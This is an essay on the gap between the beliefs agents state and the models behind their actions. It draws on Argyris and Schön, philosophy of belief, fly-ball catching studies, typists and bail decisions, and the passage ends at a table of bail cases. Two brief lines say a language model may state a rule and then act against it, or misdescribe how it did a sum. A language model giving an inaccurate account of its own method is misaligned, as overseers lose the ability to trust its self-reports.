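# Judging competence from the models agents act on and the beliefs they state

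## What an agent says it believes and what its actions assume

People often act on assumptions that differ from the beliefs they state. A manager recommends listening to staff, then talks over them in the next meeting. A driver agrees that speeding saves almost no time but speeds whenever she is late. A language model, an artificial intelligence (AI) system trained to produce text, may likewise state a rule correctly and then choose against it. Conversely, many people do something well but give a wrong account of how they do it.

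Researchers in psychology, organisational studies, economics and AI study how an agent's stated beliefs relate to the assumptions behind its actions, and philosophers have argued about this for about a century. The relationship matters in practice for judging competence. An employer, examiner or safety evaluator must predict from what an agent says and does how it will manage in situations where nobody has yet seen it. When its words and actions disagree, the evaluator needs to know what each is evidence of.

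### A thermostat and five terms

Suppose Marta has an ordinary boiler that is either on or off. The thermostat switches it off when the room reaches the temperature on the dial. Until then the boiler gives out heat at the same rate whether the dial reads 20 degrees or 28, so turning the dial past the temperature she wants does not warm the room any faster. Marta comes home to a room at 14 degrees, wants it at 20, and turns the dial to 28.

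When asked how the boiler works, Marta answers, correctly, that it runs at one rate until the room reaches the setting. That is her *stated belief*, what an agent says is true, or says it expects, when asked or when explaining itself. But she uses the dial as if it were a tap, with a bigger turn giving more heat. If the tap idea explains what she does over many evenings better than its rivals do, it is her *model in use*, the assumptions about how a situation works that best explain what an agent does in it. Attributing this model to her is a hypothesis about a pattern in her actions, and further actions can overturn it. It doesn't imply that she has ever thought the words "it works like a tap".

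A *self-report* is what an agent says about its own beliefs, methods, abilities or likely behaviour. Marta's statement "I always set the dial to the temperature I want" is a self-report, while "The boiler runs at one rate" is a statement about the boiler. Her self-report is false even though the statement about the boiler is true, so someone who checks only whether she understands boilers will not discover the error.

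*Performance* is what the agent did on a particular occasion or test. On Tuesday Marta turned the dial to 28, remembered to turn it back when the room felt right, and spent the evening at a comfortable 20 degrees. A person with the right idea would have done no better. *Competence* is the ability to get good results across a stated range of situations, including ones not yet met. On Wednesday the phone rings, she forgets the dial, and the room climbs to 26. Whether Marta is competent depends on the range. She probably is for evenings with nothing to distract her, but not for evenings when she goes out and leaves the boiler running. Poor performance can also mislead, since a flat battery in the thermostat will spoil a heating engineer's evening but reveal almost nothing about what the engineer can do.

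### Argyris and Schön's two theories

The best-known version of this distinction comes from the 1974 book *Theory in Practice* by Chris Argyris, who studied organisations at Yale and then Harvard, and Donald Schön. It grew out of a 1971 request from Charles E. Brown, who was training administrators to start reforms in schools and asked how to make his trainees more effective. Argyris and Schön came to suspect that the trainees had trouble learning new ideas mainly because older ideas already determined their actions. Gall (2001), in *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*, collected the book's central passages with their page numbers.

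Argyris and Schön regard deliberate behaviour as the product of a *theory of action*, which always has the form "in situation S, to get consequence C, under assumptions a₁ to aₙ, do A". In Marta's case, S is a cold room, C is 20 degrees soon, A is turning the dial to 28, and the assumptions include "a higher setting gives more heat per minute" and "I'll be here to turn it down". The theory she would give if asked has the same S and C, but a different A (set the dial to 20) and a different assumption about the boiler.

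A person's *espoused theory* is the one he gives when asked how he would behave. His *theory-in-use* is the one that governs what he does. The two can conflict without his knowing it. "Model in use" is another name for theory-in-use that emphasizes its assumptions. Argyris and Schön's term covers more than assumptions, because a theory-in-use also serves what they called governing variables. These are quantities, such as anxiety, self-esteem or time spent with others, that a person tries to keep within an acceptable range. *Chris Argyris*, an overview of his work on the education site infed, gives an everyday example. Someone hurries out of the office and explains that a client has a crisis, when in fact the paperwork had become tiring and he expected an outing to bring relief. His assumptions about the client could be the same under both explanations, but he has misdescribed his goal.

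Anderson, in *Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning*, warns against reducing the gap between stated beliefs and actions to "people don't do what they say", and she retells an example from Argyris that shows why. A management consultant, asked how he would handle a disagreement with a client, said he would state his understanding of it and then agree with the client on what data would settle it. A tape of him in such a disagreement showed him pressing his own view and dismissing the client's. A single action is neither true nor false, and it predicts nothing by itself. Comparing it with what he said becomes useful once the investigator writes down a second theory that would explain his behaviour on the tape: disagreements are contests, and the way to handle a contest is to control it. Each theory then predicts how he will treat the next client, and an observer can check which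 prediction is right.

People are largely unaware of their theories-in-use, so an investigator cannot simply ask for them, as Dick and Dalmau point out in *Argyris and Schön*. Argyris and Schön compared the task to working out the grammar of a language from speech. The linguist proposes a rule, meets sentences that break it, and proposes a better rule, while allowing that speakers sometimes make mistakes. In the same way, the investigator has to account for the regularities in someone's behaviour, for lapses that some inhibition explains, and for the possibility that the person holds two inconsistent theories at once. Argyris and Schön worked from role play, taped discussions and, above all, cases that participants wrote up in a common format.

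Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, describes one such exercise in full. Fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation, including the chief executive, read sentences that a manager, Y, had used to tell an older officer, X, that his work had fallen below standard. They judged how effective Y had been and gave him advice. Then they imagined that Y had asked for their opinion and wrote out the conversation in two columns, with the spoken words on the right and, on the left, any thoughts and feelings they would have kept to themselves.

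The officers judged that Y had been blunt, insensitive and one-sided, and that such treatment makes people defensive and stops them learning. Argyris pointed out that telling Y so would itself be blunt and insensitive. They replied that none of them would actually say it to him. In the written conversations, however, five officers told Y their verdict outright. The other ten "eased in" by asking him questions, such as what he supposed X had been thinking, that were meant to lead him to see his own mistake. The officers had advised Y against controlling the conversation alone and passing judgement on X, yet they controlled their own conversations with Y and passed judgement on him, apparently without noticing.

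The two theories behind the ten gentler conversations are roughly as follows, written in the form the book uses. The wording of the assumptions is reconstructed from Argyris's account.

| | Theory the officers stated | Theory that fits what they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Situation S | A colleague has handled something badly and doesn't know it | The same |
| Consequence C | He learns from it | He sees the mistake, and can't blame me for upsetting him |
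| Assumptions a1 to an | People get defensive when others judge them; his side of the story matters | My verdict is obviously right; he would get defensive if I said it; he won't notice where my questions lead |
| Action A | Ask for his view, listen, share control | Ask questions that lead him to the verdict I have already reached |

Argyris reports the same result from 27 groups, slightly under 1,000 people of both sexes and of various ages, positions and cultures. This is some evidence of a common human habit in awkward conversations, but it is weaker than the number suggests. The officers wrote Y's lines as well as their own, so their dialogues are imagined. Argyris tells readers who try the exercise not to worry about accuracy, since if his theory is correct they cannot write anything that conflicts with their theory-in-use. This assumes the theory that the exercise should help establish.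 It also takes a lot of interpretation to get from "What do you think he was thinking?" to "unilateral control". Argyris calls this kind of interpretation the *ladder of inference*, which runs from the words spoken, through their ordinary meaning, to the meanings people impose through their own theories and finally those the researcher imposes. His own conclusions belong to that last stage. The consultant's tape at least starts from words that somebody really said to a client.

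The exercise also does not rule out a rival explanation, that the officers lacked skill. They may have meant to run an open conversation and been unable to do it, just as a tennis pupil can describe a good serve and fail to hit one without holding a second, secret theory of serving. Argyris's best reply is that the failures are very similar, whereas failures caused only by lack of skill should vary. This has some force, but people who lack a skill may well fall back on the same default.

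It is unclear what could count against the theory. Bernie Neville of La Trobe University and either Dick or Dalmau once ran a workshop in which school principals willingly described a failing they shared, but came close to rioting when told that the values behind it included winning and avoiding honest confrontation. Dick and Dalmau take the anger as typical defensiveness about a real gap, but people also get angry when someone describes them wrongly. Independent tests would help, but Anderson, whose text derives from a 1994 thesis, knew of none by anyone but Argyris. The infed overview likewise cautions that Argyris or his associates did the great majority of the research. These doubts do little to weaken the distinction between the two theories, but the claim that nearly everybody shares one defensive theory-in-use needs outside support.

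In their 1974 book, Argyris and Schön argued that making a theory-in-use explicit helps when a person is failing and can't see why, because it gives him something to criticise. If the theory works, there may be nothing to gain from spelling it out. They also saw that a false theory can make predictions that always come true. A teacher who believes that his pupils are stupid treats them so that they behave stupidly, and when he asks them questions, he hears the stupid answers he predicted. Argyris and Schön called such a theory *self-sealing*. More years in the same classroom will only make the teacher surer of his wrong model of the children, because his forecasts keep proving accurate.

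### What an action leaves open

Marta's turn of the dial to 28 is, on its own, only weak evidence that she treats it as a tap, because any action depends on what the agent believes, what it wants and how carefully it chose. Marta may have flu and want the room at 28, or she may have grabbed the dial on her way to the kitchen without reading it. Both explanations fit her action as well as the tap explanation does, and both are consistent with her understanding the boiler correctly.

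Watching Marta for more evenings helps only if her actions on those evenings depend on how she thinks the boiler works. When the room is already at 19 and she is in no hurry, she will turn the dial to 20 under either model, so even a thousand such evenings wouldn't show the observer which one she uses. A cold room and a hurry make a *diagnostic situation*, one in which rival models in use predict different actions. She will set the dial to 28 if she thinks it works like a tap, and to 20 if she doesn't. The other two explanations need their own checks. If she turns the dial back down once the room reaches 20, she never wanted the room at 28. If she overshoots every time and never undershoots, carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless errors go in both directions.

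This is a problem of *identifiability*, which means whether the available data could single out one explanation among those that fit. Identifiability depends on both the data and the set of explanations, and better analysis cannot make up for observations from the wrong situations. Researchers have written equations for how action depends on belief, goal and care, and use them to infer models from recorded behaviour. Even with these equations, inferring a belief from an action requires knowing or assuming the agent's goal and care.

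### A correct answer may be borrowed

An agent's statements can also be a poor guide to its competence. The agent may be lying, and even a sincere, correct answer can come from somewhere other than its own understanding. Zerner (2025), in *Models vs beliefs*, gives an example from basketball. The podcaster Ben Taylor ranked the best individual peaks of the century and put Draymond Green 22nd. Zerner's own model, which weighs shot creation, defence, statistics, awards and reputation, puts Green at around 45th. Yet if an all-knowing judge offered him a million dollars for the right answer, Zerner would say 22nd, because he trusts his own model somewhat but Taylor's more.

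If 22 is right, Zerner collects the money, but his answer isn't a sign of his skill at rating players. Asking him about a player whom Taylor has not ranked would test that skill, because he would have only his own model to go on. Some examiners change the numbers in a textbook problem for the same reason.

One commenter on the post saw nothing puzzling, arguing that Zerner and Taylor are answering different questions in the same words and that Zerner's 22 is just a prediction of somebody else's answer. Zerner replied that the disagreement is real because both of them rank players by roughly the same thing, how much a player improves a team's chance of winning a championship. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought that people need not follow their explicit models even when they form a belief entirely on their own. He thought explicit models are useful because others can read and check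 them, while good judgement may draw on things that nobody can put into words.

A belief borrowed from an expert can guide action as firmly as any other. Zerner, for example, would bet a million dollars on his. Choosing the right expert is also a competence, and often a more useful one than building your own model. But borrowed beliefs cover only the questions the expert has answered.

### Which of the two is the belief?

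So far "stated belief" and "model in use" have been labels for two things an assessor can investigate. Philosophers have also asked which of the two should be called "belief". The case that raises this question most clearly comes from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010).

Juliet, a white philosophy professor in the United States, has critically studied the literature on race and intelligence and is convinced that all races are equally intelligent. She sincerely argues for this view. Yet on the first day of term, the Black students never look bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white student would, and her grading and handling of class discussion show the same bias. She may know this about herself and try to correct it. Does Juliet believe that the races are intellectually equal?

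Juliet is an invented character, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* reports that many studies found that awareness of stereotypes can affect people's judgements and behaviour relatively independently of the attitudes they report. Much of the related evidence comes from timing tasks, in which most subjects respond faster to a word such as "lazy" after seeing "black" than after seeing "white". A difference in reaction time is much less than Juliet's whole pattern of conduct, so these experiments suggest that someone like her could exist but don't show how common such people are.

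The oldest answer is to measure belief by action. The Cambridge philosopher Ramsey (1926) proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by how far he would act on it. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is right and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The distance he would go out of his way to ask shows how confident he is. If the wrong road would delay him by an hour and he would spend at most six minutes asking, he puts the chance that he is wrong at about one in ten, because six minutes is a tenth of an hour. Ramsey's best argument is that the obvious alternative, measuring how strongly a belief feels, gives absurd results, since people feel nothing about the things they take most for granted.

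The calculation works only if the traveller's goals are already known and his choices are consistent. If he hates talking to strangers, the six minutes mean something else. Ramsey retreated slightly from the psychological reading of the theory in his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, the numbers are the degrees of belief that would make a person's choices cohere, and they need not measure anything in his mind. Juliet is a harder case because she acts both when she defends equality before a hostile audience, at some personal sacrifice, and when she marks an essay, and these actions give different answers about what she believes.

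In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle treated belief as a matter of what a person says, does, feels and imagines. To believe that the ice is thin is to say so and to agree when others say so, but also to skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn people. Ryle also argued that knowing how to do something is more than knowing truths about it. A chess player who can recite every principle of the game may still play badly. Many philosophers had supposed that doing something intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. Ryle replied that consulting a rule can itself be done well or stupidly, so if doing it well required consulting a further rule, and so on, nobody could ever start.

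Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered in 2001 that knowledge of a truth can guide an action without any separate act of consulting it. If so, the regress never begins, and knowing how may be a kind of knowing that. They may be right about the regress, but this does not answer the example of the bad chess player, which matters more for judging competence. It is also easy to explain away a missing item on Ryle's list of signs that someone believes the ice is thin, and with enough such excuses one could credit anybody with any belief. A skater who gives no warning, for example, may not have seen the other skaters or may want them to fall in, and neither counts against his believing that the ice is thin.

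Tamar Gendler argued in 2008 that when people's sincere judgements conflict with their behaviour, the judgements show what they believe. Visitors to the glass-floored walkway above the Grand Canyon know that it will hold them but still tremble. Gendler argues that belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and more evidence that the walkway is safe would not stop the trembling. She attributes it instead to an *alief*, an automatic bundle of impression, feeling and impulse. On this account, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Aaron Zimmerman, who holds a similar view, adds an argument from how people treat each other. In Schwitzgebel's version of Zimmerman's example, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed but twice drives to it anyway. It would be silly to call Ben ignorant or to argue with him about the bridge, because he already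 knows it is closed.

*Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post on the Brains philosophy blog, gives a third argument for this side, which is that beliefs affect behaviour systematically and predictably and implicit attitudes don't. That may be true of the associations in timing experiments, but it isn't true of Juliet, whose reactions to students, job applicants and cashiers are predictable.

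Juliet's case also raises the main objection to Gendler. Unlike trembling, grading an essay is slow, thoughtful work, which belief is supposed to guide. Her hidden assumption also responds to evidence. A Black applicant can convince her that he is intelligent, but she requires more evidence than she would from a white applicant. A state that determines how much proof she demands looks a good deal like a belief. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* traces the appeal of siding with speech to two ideas, that beliefs are intelligent states and that only language and conscious reasoning are sophisticated enough to qualify. Anyone persuaded by Ryle's examples of skilled performers will doubt the second idea.

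Schwitzgebel answers that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. He compares the case to his computer, which is stable except after a print job. He could call it stable to a son who wants to play games on a plane but not to a friend who wants to print a dissertation, and the careful answer describes when it crashes. If believing something means having a large cluster of dispositions, some people will have only part of the cluster, and no sharp line separates enough from too little. He argues that the leading rival theories of belief must also allow for in-between cases, since a person can partly fill whatever role or pattern they identify with belief. He replies to Zimmerman that our reactions to Ben are mixed too. We don't lecture him on the bridge, but we may remind him of the email, and he may well call himself stupid for thinking the bridge was open.

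Against him, one can complain that "in-between" names the puzzle without explaining it. Juliet is not wavering, and she is not half convinced. Her conduct divides in an orderly way, with argument on one side and first impressions on the other, and Gendler's two states at least account for the order. Schwitzgebel can answer that his view calls for exactly that description, finer than yes or no, and that a single degree of confidence could never capture it. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves the explaining to psychology. (Other philosophers in the debate hold that someone like Juliet believes the opposite of what she says, or believes both things, or shifts between the two.)

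### What an assessor can say either way

Everyone in this dispute expects Juliet to defend equality in a debate tomorrow and to under-mark some of her students on Friday. They disagree mainly about whether to say she believes in equality. The answer may matter a great deal for how far to blame her, but it matters much less for judging her competence, because the assessor can report both patterns and the conditions under which each appears. A debating society can then look up how she argues, and a student choosing courses can look up how she marks.

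Juliet's sincere judgement shows that she has the relevant information, can reason from it and can defend it under challenge, unlike a colleague who has never looked at the evidence. A lecture on race and intelligence would therefore not help her, since she could give it herself, just as a second email would not help Ben. Taking the names off the essays might help Juliet, and a note on his steering wheel might help Ben. On any of these theories of belief, both have the information, but their decisions don't reflect it.

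A mismatch between stated beliefs and actions does not by itself show dishonesty, and Juliet sincerely believes what she says. To find out whether her grading departs from it, an assessor would give her comparable essays with and without names. This is a diagnostic situation, like Marta's cold evening, because the two sets of assumptions predict different marks. Essays from students she cannot tell apart would not answer the question, however many she graded.

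Some situations are too rare or too costly to stage. Schwitzgebel describes another character, Kaipeng, who has accepted the Stoic arguments that death is not bad and recites them with conviction, but trembles on the battlefield. Before the battle, an assessor has only his recitation to go on, which is good evidence mainly of what he will say in the future. It would deserve more weight if Kaipeng had a record of correctly predicting his own conduct in lesser dangers, which an assessor can check in advance.

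## Catching a ball: skilled action with a mistaken explanation

Unlike Marta, who explains her boiler correctly but operates it badly, many people can run to the right place to catch a high ball, then explain how they did it in a way that cannot be true. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) studied this in three experiments, giving people more help with the explanation each time. They used only balls that come straight at the catcher, who just has to decide whether to stay put, run forward or run back.

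In the first experiment, 18 people aged 19 to 27, who all considered themselves above average at ball games, imagined someone throwing balls to them from 20 metres away. They could catch one ball without moving, one would drop short and one would go over their heads. They explained how they would know which was which and, if they had to run, how they would know they were running fast enough.

Some of them credited "experience", surely rightly, but couldn't say what it had taught them. The others said they used the top of the ball's flight. They typically said they would stay put if the top was halfway between the thrower and themselves, run forward if it was closer to the thrower, and run back if it was closer to them. Only one person mentioned the angle at which he looked up at the ball, which the researchers think catchers use. He was a physics graduate student working from first principles.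 He said he had never thought of it before, and his account of how the angle guides a catcher was wrong.

The top-of-flight theory would suit a spectator at the side of the pitch, who sees the ball rise and then fall. Reed and colleagues suspect that people imagine this side view when they answer. Their explanation sounds like one from a textbook, much as a language model may say that it added two numbers by carrying the one when it used a different method.

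### The angle of gaze

To see what the angle can tell a catcher, ignore air resistance for now and suppose that a ball leaves the thrower's hand at eye level and comes down to the catcher's eye T seconds later. Its horizontal speed V stays the same throughout, so after t seconds it still has a horizontal distance of V(T − t) to cover. Its height above eye level at that moment is gt(T − t)/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. The tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the horizontal distance, and T − t cancels:

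tan(angle) = [gt(T − t)/2] ÷ [V(T − t)] = gt/2V

The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate from the throw to the catch. If V is 10 metres per second and the flight lasts two seconds, the thrower is 20 metres away and the tangent grows by 0.245 every half-second. The angle goes from 0 to 14, 26, 36 and 44 degrees, rising by a little less each time. The ball starts to fall after one second, but the catcher's gaze keeps rising because the ball is also getting closer, which raises the angle more than the loss of height lowers it.

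If the catcher stands 4 metres too far back, the horizontal distance is 24 − 10t metres, so nothing cancels, and the angle rises and then falls. If the catcher stands 4 metres too close, the angle rises steeply.

| Seconds after the throw | Right place (20 m) | Too far back (24 m) | Too close (16 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14° | 11° | 18° |
| 1 (top of flight) | 26° | 19° | 39° |
| 1.5 | 36° | 22° | 75° |
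| 2 | 44° | 0° | Ball has passed overhead |

A catcher can tell whether he is in the right place from how the tangent of the angle changes, but not from any single angle, since 19 degrees after one second would be correct for a faster ball. For the catcher who is too far back, the tangent grows by 0.19 in the first half-second, 0.16 in the second and 0.06 in the third, and this slowing growth is a signal to run forward. For the one who is too close, it grows by 0.33, then 0.48, then 2.86, and this quickening growth is a signal to run back.

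Chapman pointed out in 1968 that the tangent grows steadily only for someone standing where the ball will land. His proof ignores air resistance, which can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. But in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) cite their own earlier proof that the two signals almost always indicate the right direction, however air resistance affects the flight.

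### How fielders run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a professional-level cricketer, as they chased balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The machine fired about 50 balls at each man at varying speeds, so that they landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind him. Each ball was in the air for about three seconds. In 74 per cent of catches, the fielder was running in the right direction within 0.84 seconds.

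A ball that flies for three seconds is at its highest after about a second and a half, so these fielders had chosen their direction well before they saw the event that supposedly guides them. If fielders predict where the top will be, as a defender of the top-of-flight theory might say, then whatever they use to predict it guides their running, and the theory leaves that out. A catcher in the right place also can't see when the ball is at the top, because his gaze rises smoothly through that moment. And air resistance makes a ball come down more steeply than it went up, which puts the top of its flight past halfway, so a catcher who followed the theory would back away even if he was already in the right place.

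The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent of the angle growing at a nearly steady rate, so the angle itself rose more and more slowly. McLeod and Dienes found a reliable departure from this steady rate in only one of 15 randomly sampled catches by one man, and in two of 27 catches by the others. Stationary people seem to use the same cue. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* describes an experiment in which Zaal and Michaels asked people whether virtual balls would pass in front of their heads or behind them, and the response times were consistent with this.

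The strategy works because the tangent is height divided by distance. As the ball drops to eye level, its height goes to zero, so the tangent can stay above zero only if the distance also goes to zero, which means that the fielder and the ball meet. This holds with or without air resistance, and the fielder does not need to know where they will meet.

McLeod and Dienes think that a fielder doesn't know where the ball will land. Their fielders were still running when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When the machine fired the ball more steeply, so that it took four seconds instead of three to come down at a similar distance, the fielder ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball. If he had known where it would land, he could have got there early and waited. But the experiments did not test this knowledge directly, and McLeod and Dienes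 allow that fielders might have it without using it.

A rival account for balls that go off to one side is the *linear optical trajectory* theory, according to which a fielder runs so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. McLeod, Reed and Dienes replied in *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* that in data the theory's supporters had published, balls that were going to land behind the fielder gave the cue that should have sent him forward. They admitted elsewhere that their own account at first explained how fast a fielder runs but not which path he takes. The dispute matters little for the 2010 experiments, because the rival theory has no alternative strategy for a ball coming straight at the catcher.

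*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) proposes a newer rival to the gaze account. In this model, a fielder keeps updating a forecast of where and when the ball will land, using what he sees together with the ball's usual size and the strength of gravity. The two accounts predict almost the same running in normal gravity, so observing more ordinary catches would not show which is right. To test them, the study had eleven people chase footballs in virtual reality under normal gravity and under gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Their paths changed with gravity in a way that the forecasting model reproduced and a gaze-based model could not, even with extra adjustable settings.

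This is good evidence that people can use some knowledge of gravity, but the task may have encouraged them to do so. Every ball went partly to one side and disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and the participants never learned whether they had been in the right place. It is less clear that fielders predict this way when they can see a real ball all the way into their hands.

### Naming the cue

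People might know about the angle of gaze without thinking it worth mentioning, so in their second experiment Reed and colleagues explained it to the participants, using a rising rocket and a descending parachutist as examples. The participants were 24 students, whose experience ranged from no regular ball games to top amateur level. They imagined someone 8 metres away gently throwing five balls: one that fell short, three that they caught (at knee height, in front of the eye and high above the head), and one that flew over them. For each ball, they described how the angle would change and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Three judges marked the descriptions.

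Average accuracy reached 98 per cent for some balls but was 28 per cent for the ball caught in front of the eye. Most students said their gaze would go up and then down, and a third of them said it would rise and fall symmetrically around the top of the flight. They were about as confident of this as of their correct answers. Those who played at university or regional level did no better than the rest. Agreement between the judges was low (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), but inconsistent marking is unlikely to explain so large a gap in accuracy.

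Even the correct answers may have come from the mistaken theory. Someone who assumes that his gaze rises and falls with the ball will be right about a ball that falls short. He will also be right about one that flies over him, since he can easily picture himself looking straight up as it passes. But the assumption is wrong for a ball caught at eye level, because his gaze keeps rising while the ball falls. The eye-level catch is therefore the useful test of whether people are reporting what they have seen or working it out from a mental picture. People were also similarly confident about all five balls, which suggests that every answer had the same source.

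In the third experiment, nine students chose from a list of seven descriptions that included the right one, "up at a decreasing rate". They chose first after imagining the throws, as before. Each then faced 20 real throws, with instructions to concentrate on the angle of gaze, and chose a description immediately after each one. A camera at the side recorded the ball and their eyes. Accuracy for the eye-level catch had been 28 per cent in the second experiment. In the third, it was 44 per cent after imagining the catch and 53 per cent after making it. Neither increase was statistically reliable on its own, but the total rise from 28 to 53 per cent came very close (p = 0.051).

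The researchers also picked out the catch that each student made nearest to eye level. The film showed the angle rising throughout all nine catches. One student chose the right description, six said the angle went up and then stayed constant, and two said it went up and then dropped dramatically at the last moment.

The six may have been describing fairly accurately what a slowing rise feels like. Reed and colleagues reply that the change must be detectable, because fielders in an earlier experiment controlled the angle when it was above 50 degrees, much steeper than anything here. But this shows only that people can use the change to steer their running. They might still be unable to notice it. The two who reported a drop are also partly excused, because a ball caught slightly below the eye does pull the gaze down at the very end, though the researchers think people blink through that moment.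 The second experiment is harder to explain away, because a symmetrical rise and fall is nothing like what happens.

The third experiment also found that students with more skill at ball games were more confident but no more accurate. Average confidence was 5.4 among non-players and 7.7 among skilled players, while accuracy stayed between 70 and 78 per cent. Only two of the nine students counted as skilled, so this is weak evidence. If the finding holds up, anyone choosing between explanations of catching should be careful about trusting the most confident person.

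### Shanks and St John's two tests

Some psychologists doubt that people ever act on knowledge they cannot report. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the evidence, found no satisfactory demonstration of this, and set two tests for future claims. The *information criterion* requires that the information people fail to report is what controls their behaviour. The *sensitivity criterion* requires that researchers have done all they reasonably could to get people to report what they know.

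One objection to the first test is that catchers may use some other cue that is correlated with the angle of gaze, and may be fully aware of that cue but never have been asked about it. Reed and colleagues answer that the gaze account is the only one in the literature for balls coming straight at the catcher, and that it explains 99 per cent of the variation in the data. They add that any other cue would be so closely tied to the angle that someone aware of it could work out the angle when asked.

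The forecasting model has since weakened the claim that there is only one account. The point about working out the angle also seems too hopeful, because a fielder might notice that a ball is going to carry over him and still be unable to describe this as an angle. The catches in the third experiment don't help much either, because the gaze of someone standing still rises towards any ball that arrives at his eye, whatever cue he is using. The main evidence is the films of fielders running, which are good evidence that they use something closely tied to the angle and weaker evidence for the exact rule. Still, none of these accounts gives the top of the flight any role, so the stated theory is wrong on all of them.

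The study does better on sensitivity. Reed and colleagues first asked an open question, then asked about a named cue, then offered a list containing the right answer, and finally questioned people just after a catch. Accuracy improved along the way, which they concede partly vindicates Shanks and St John's demand for better questions. The last experiment had only nine people, so it could easily have missed some reportable knowledge. But these people gave wrong answers confidently, which doesn't fit the usual complaint that people know the answer and withhold it because they are unsure.

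Shanks and St John had a different reply to the case of grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state the rules. The rules might exist only as connection strengths in a network of neurons, which nobody could report, so failing to report them would prove nothing. The rule for running to catch a ball may well be like this. In 2003, McLeod and Maass built a simulated network that received the changing angle of gaze and controlled a runner's acceleration. Nobody wrote the rule into the network, but after about 50 generations of keeping and recombining the variants that got closest to the ball, it had arrived at the strategy people use. Reed and colleagues accept this account of the rule. However, their second and third experiments asked people which way their gaze moved, and anyone can say whether they are looking up or down.

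### Typists and their keyboards

Skilled typists show a similar gap with a simpler kind of knowledge. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), 100 people took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to write the letters in their places on a drawing of a blank keyboard. On average, they typed 72 words a minute and hit the right key 94 per cent of the time, but placed only 15 letters correctly on the drawing.

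The information criterion is much less of a problem here, because a typist's fingers have to go where the keys are. Typists did better on an easier question, which asked them to locate one given key at a time, but their 79 per cent accuracy was still well below their accuracy when typing.

One common explanation is that people learn a skill consciously and then forget the details as it becomes automatic. To test this, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, taught 24 skilled typists to use a Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Even just after learning the new layout, the typists could place only 17 letters on a blank keyboard. The study found no difference between their knowledge of the two keyboards, although they had used Dvorak for about two hours and QWERTY for about 12 years. So they probably never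 had a complete map to forget. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, remembers having to memorise the keyboard in a typing class as a boy, and people who learned that way might place more letters correctly.

### What a good catcher can and cannot do

A wrong explanation of how to catch a ball is hardly any evidence that a person catches badly, because the explanation doesn't seem to guide the catching. A cricket captain choosing fielders should therefore hit them some high balls and ignore their theories about catching. A captain who relied on interviews would have marked down nearly everyone in the first experiment and favoured the physicist for something he worked out during the interview.

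The catcher's mistaken explanation is evidence about other things he might have to do, such as teaching. Reed and colleagues point out that anyone who ran so that his gaze went up and then down would never catch the ball, so a pupil who managed to follow the popular theory would get worse at catching. But adults teach children to catch by telling them to keep their eye on the ball, which is good advice, and throwing them a lot of balls, rather than by explaining a theory. A good catcher with a false theory can do both, and would be a poor choice only for writing a coaching manual.

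Good catching does not guarantee good predictions either. Skilled baseball players do badly when they have to identify a ball's true path or predict where it will land. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) note in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that the gaze account doesn't cover judging in advance whether a ball is out of reach. A captain who wants to know whether his fielder gives up too early would have to test that separately.

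Which model a fielder uses matters most in conditions he has never met. If he runs so that the tangent grows steadily, he would reach the ball in any gravity, provided he could run fast enough. But if he relies partly on a forecast that assumes Earth's gravity, he would misjudge his first catches on the Moon, and we could not predict this from his record on Earth.

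## Magistrates and doctors: the reasons given and the reasons used

Geometry and film were enough to show that the catchers' explanation was wrong. A magistrate's claim that she refused bail because the charge was serious is harder to check. The charge probably was serious, but the defendant may also have had a criminal record and nowhere to live, and the prosecutor may have asked her to refuse bail. Any of these could have decided the outcome, and a single case doesn't show which one did.

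Psychologists approach the problem with a method called *policy capturing*. They collect many decisions from one person and record, for each case, the facts she had (the *cues*) and what she decided. Then they look for rules that predict her decisions from the cues, and test them on cases left out of the fitting. The rule that predicts best is their estimate of her model in use, which here means her assumptions about which facts matter. It may predict her decisions well without describing the steps of her thinking.

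A *weighted sum* is a rule that adds points for each fact that counts against the defendant, more for some facts than for others, and he loses his freedom if the total reaches a threshold. A good fact can make up for a bad one. The *matching heuristic* goes through a list of facts in a fixed order and stops at the first one that points to custody, so nothing further down the list can change the outcome. If no fact on the list points to custody, the defendant goes free. The list may contain only one fact.

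### Eight bail decisions

Suppose a magistrate called Ruth has made these eight decisions.

| Case | Prosecutor objects to bail | Serious charge | No fixed address | Past conviction | Ruth's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Custody |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Custody |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Custody |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Custody |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Bail |
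| 6 | No | No | Yes | No | Bail |
| 7 | No | No | No | Yes | Bail |
| 8 | No | No | No | No | Bail |

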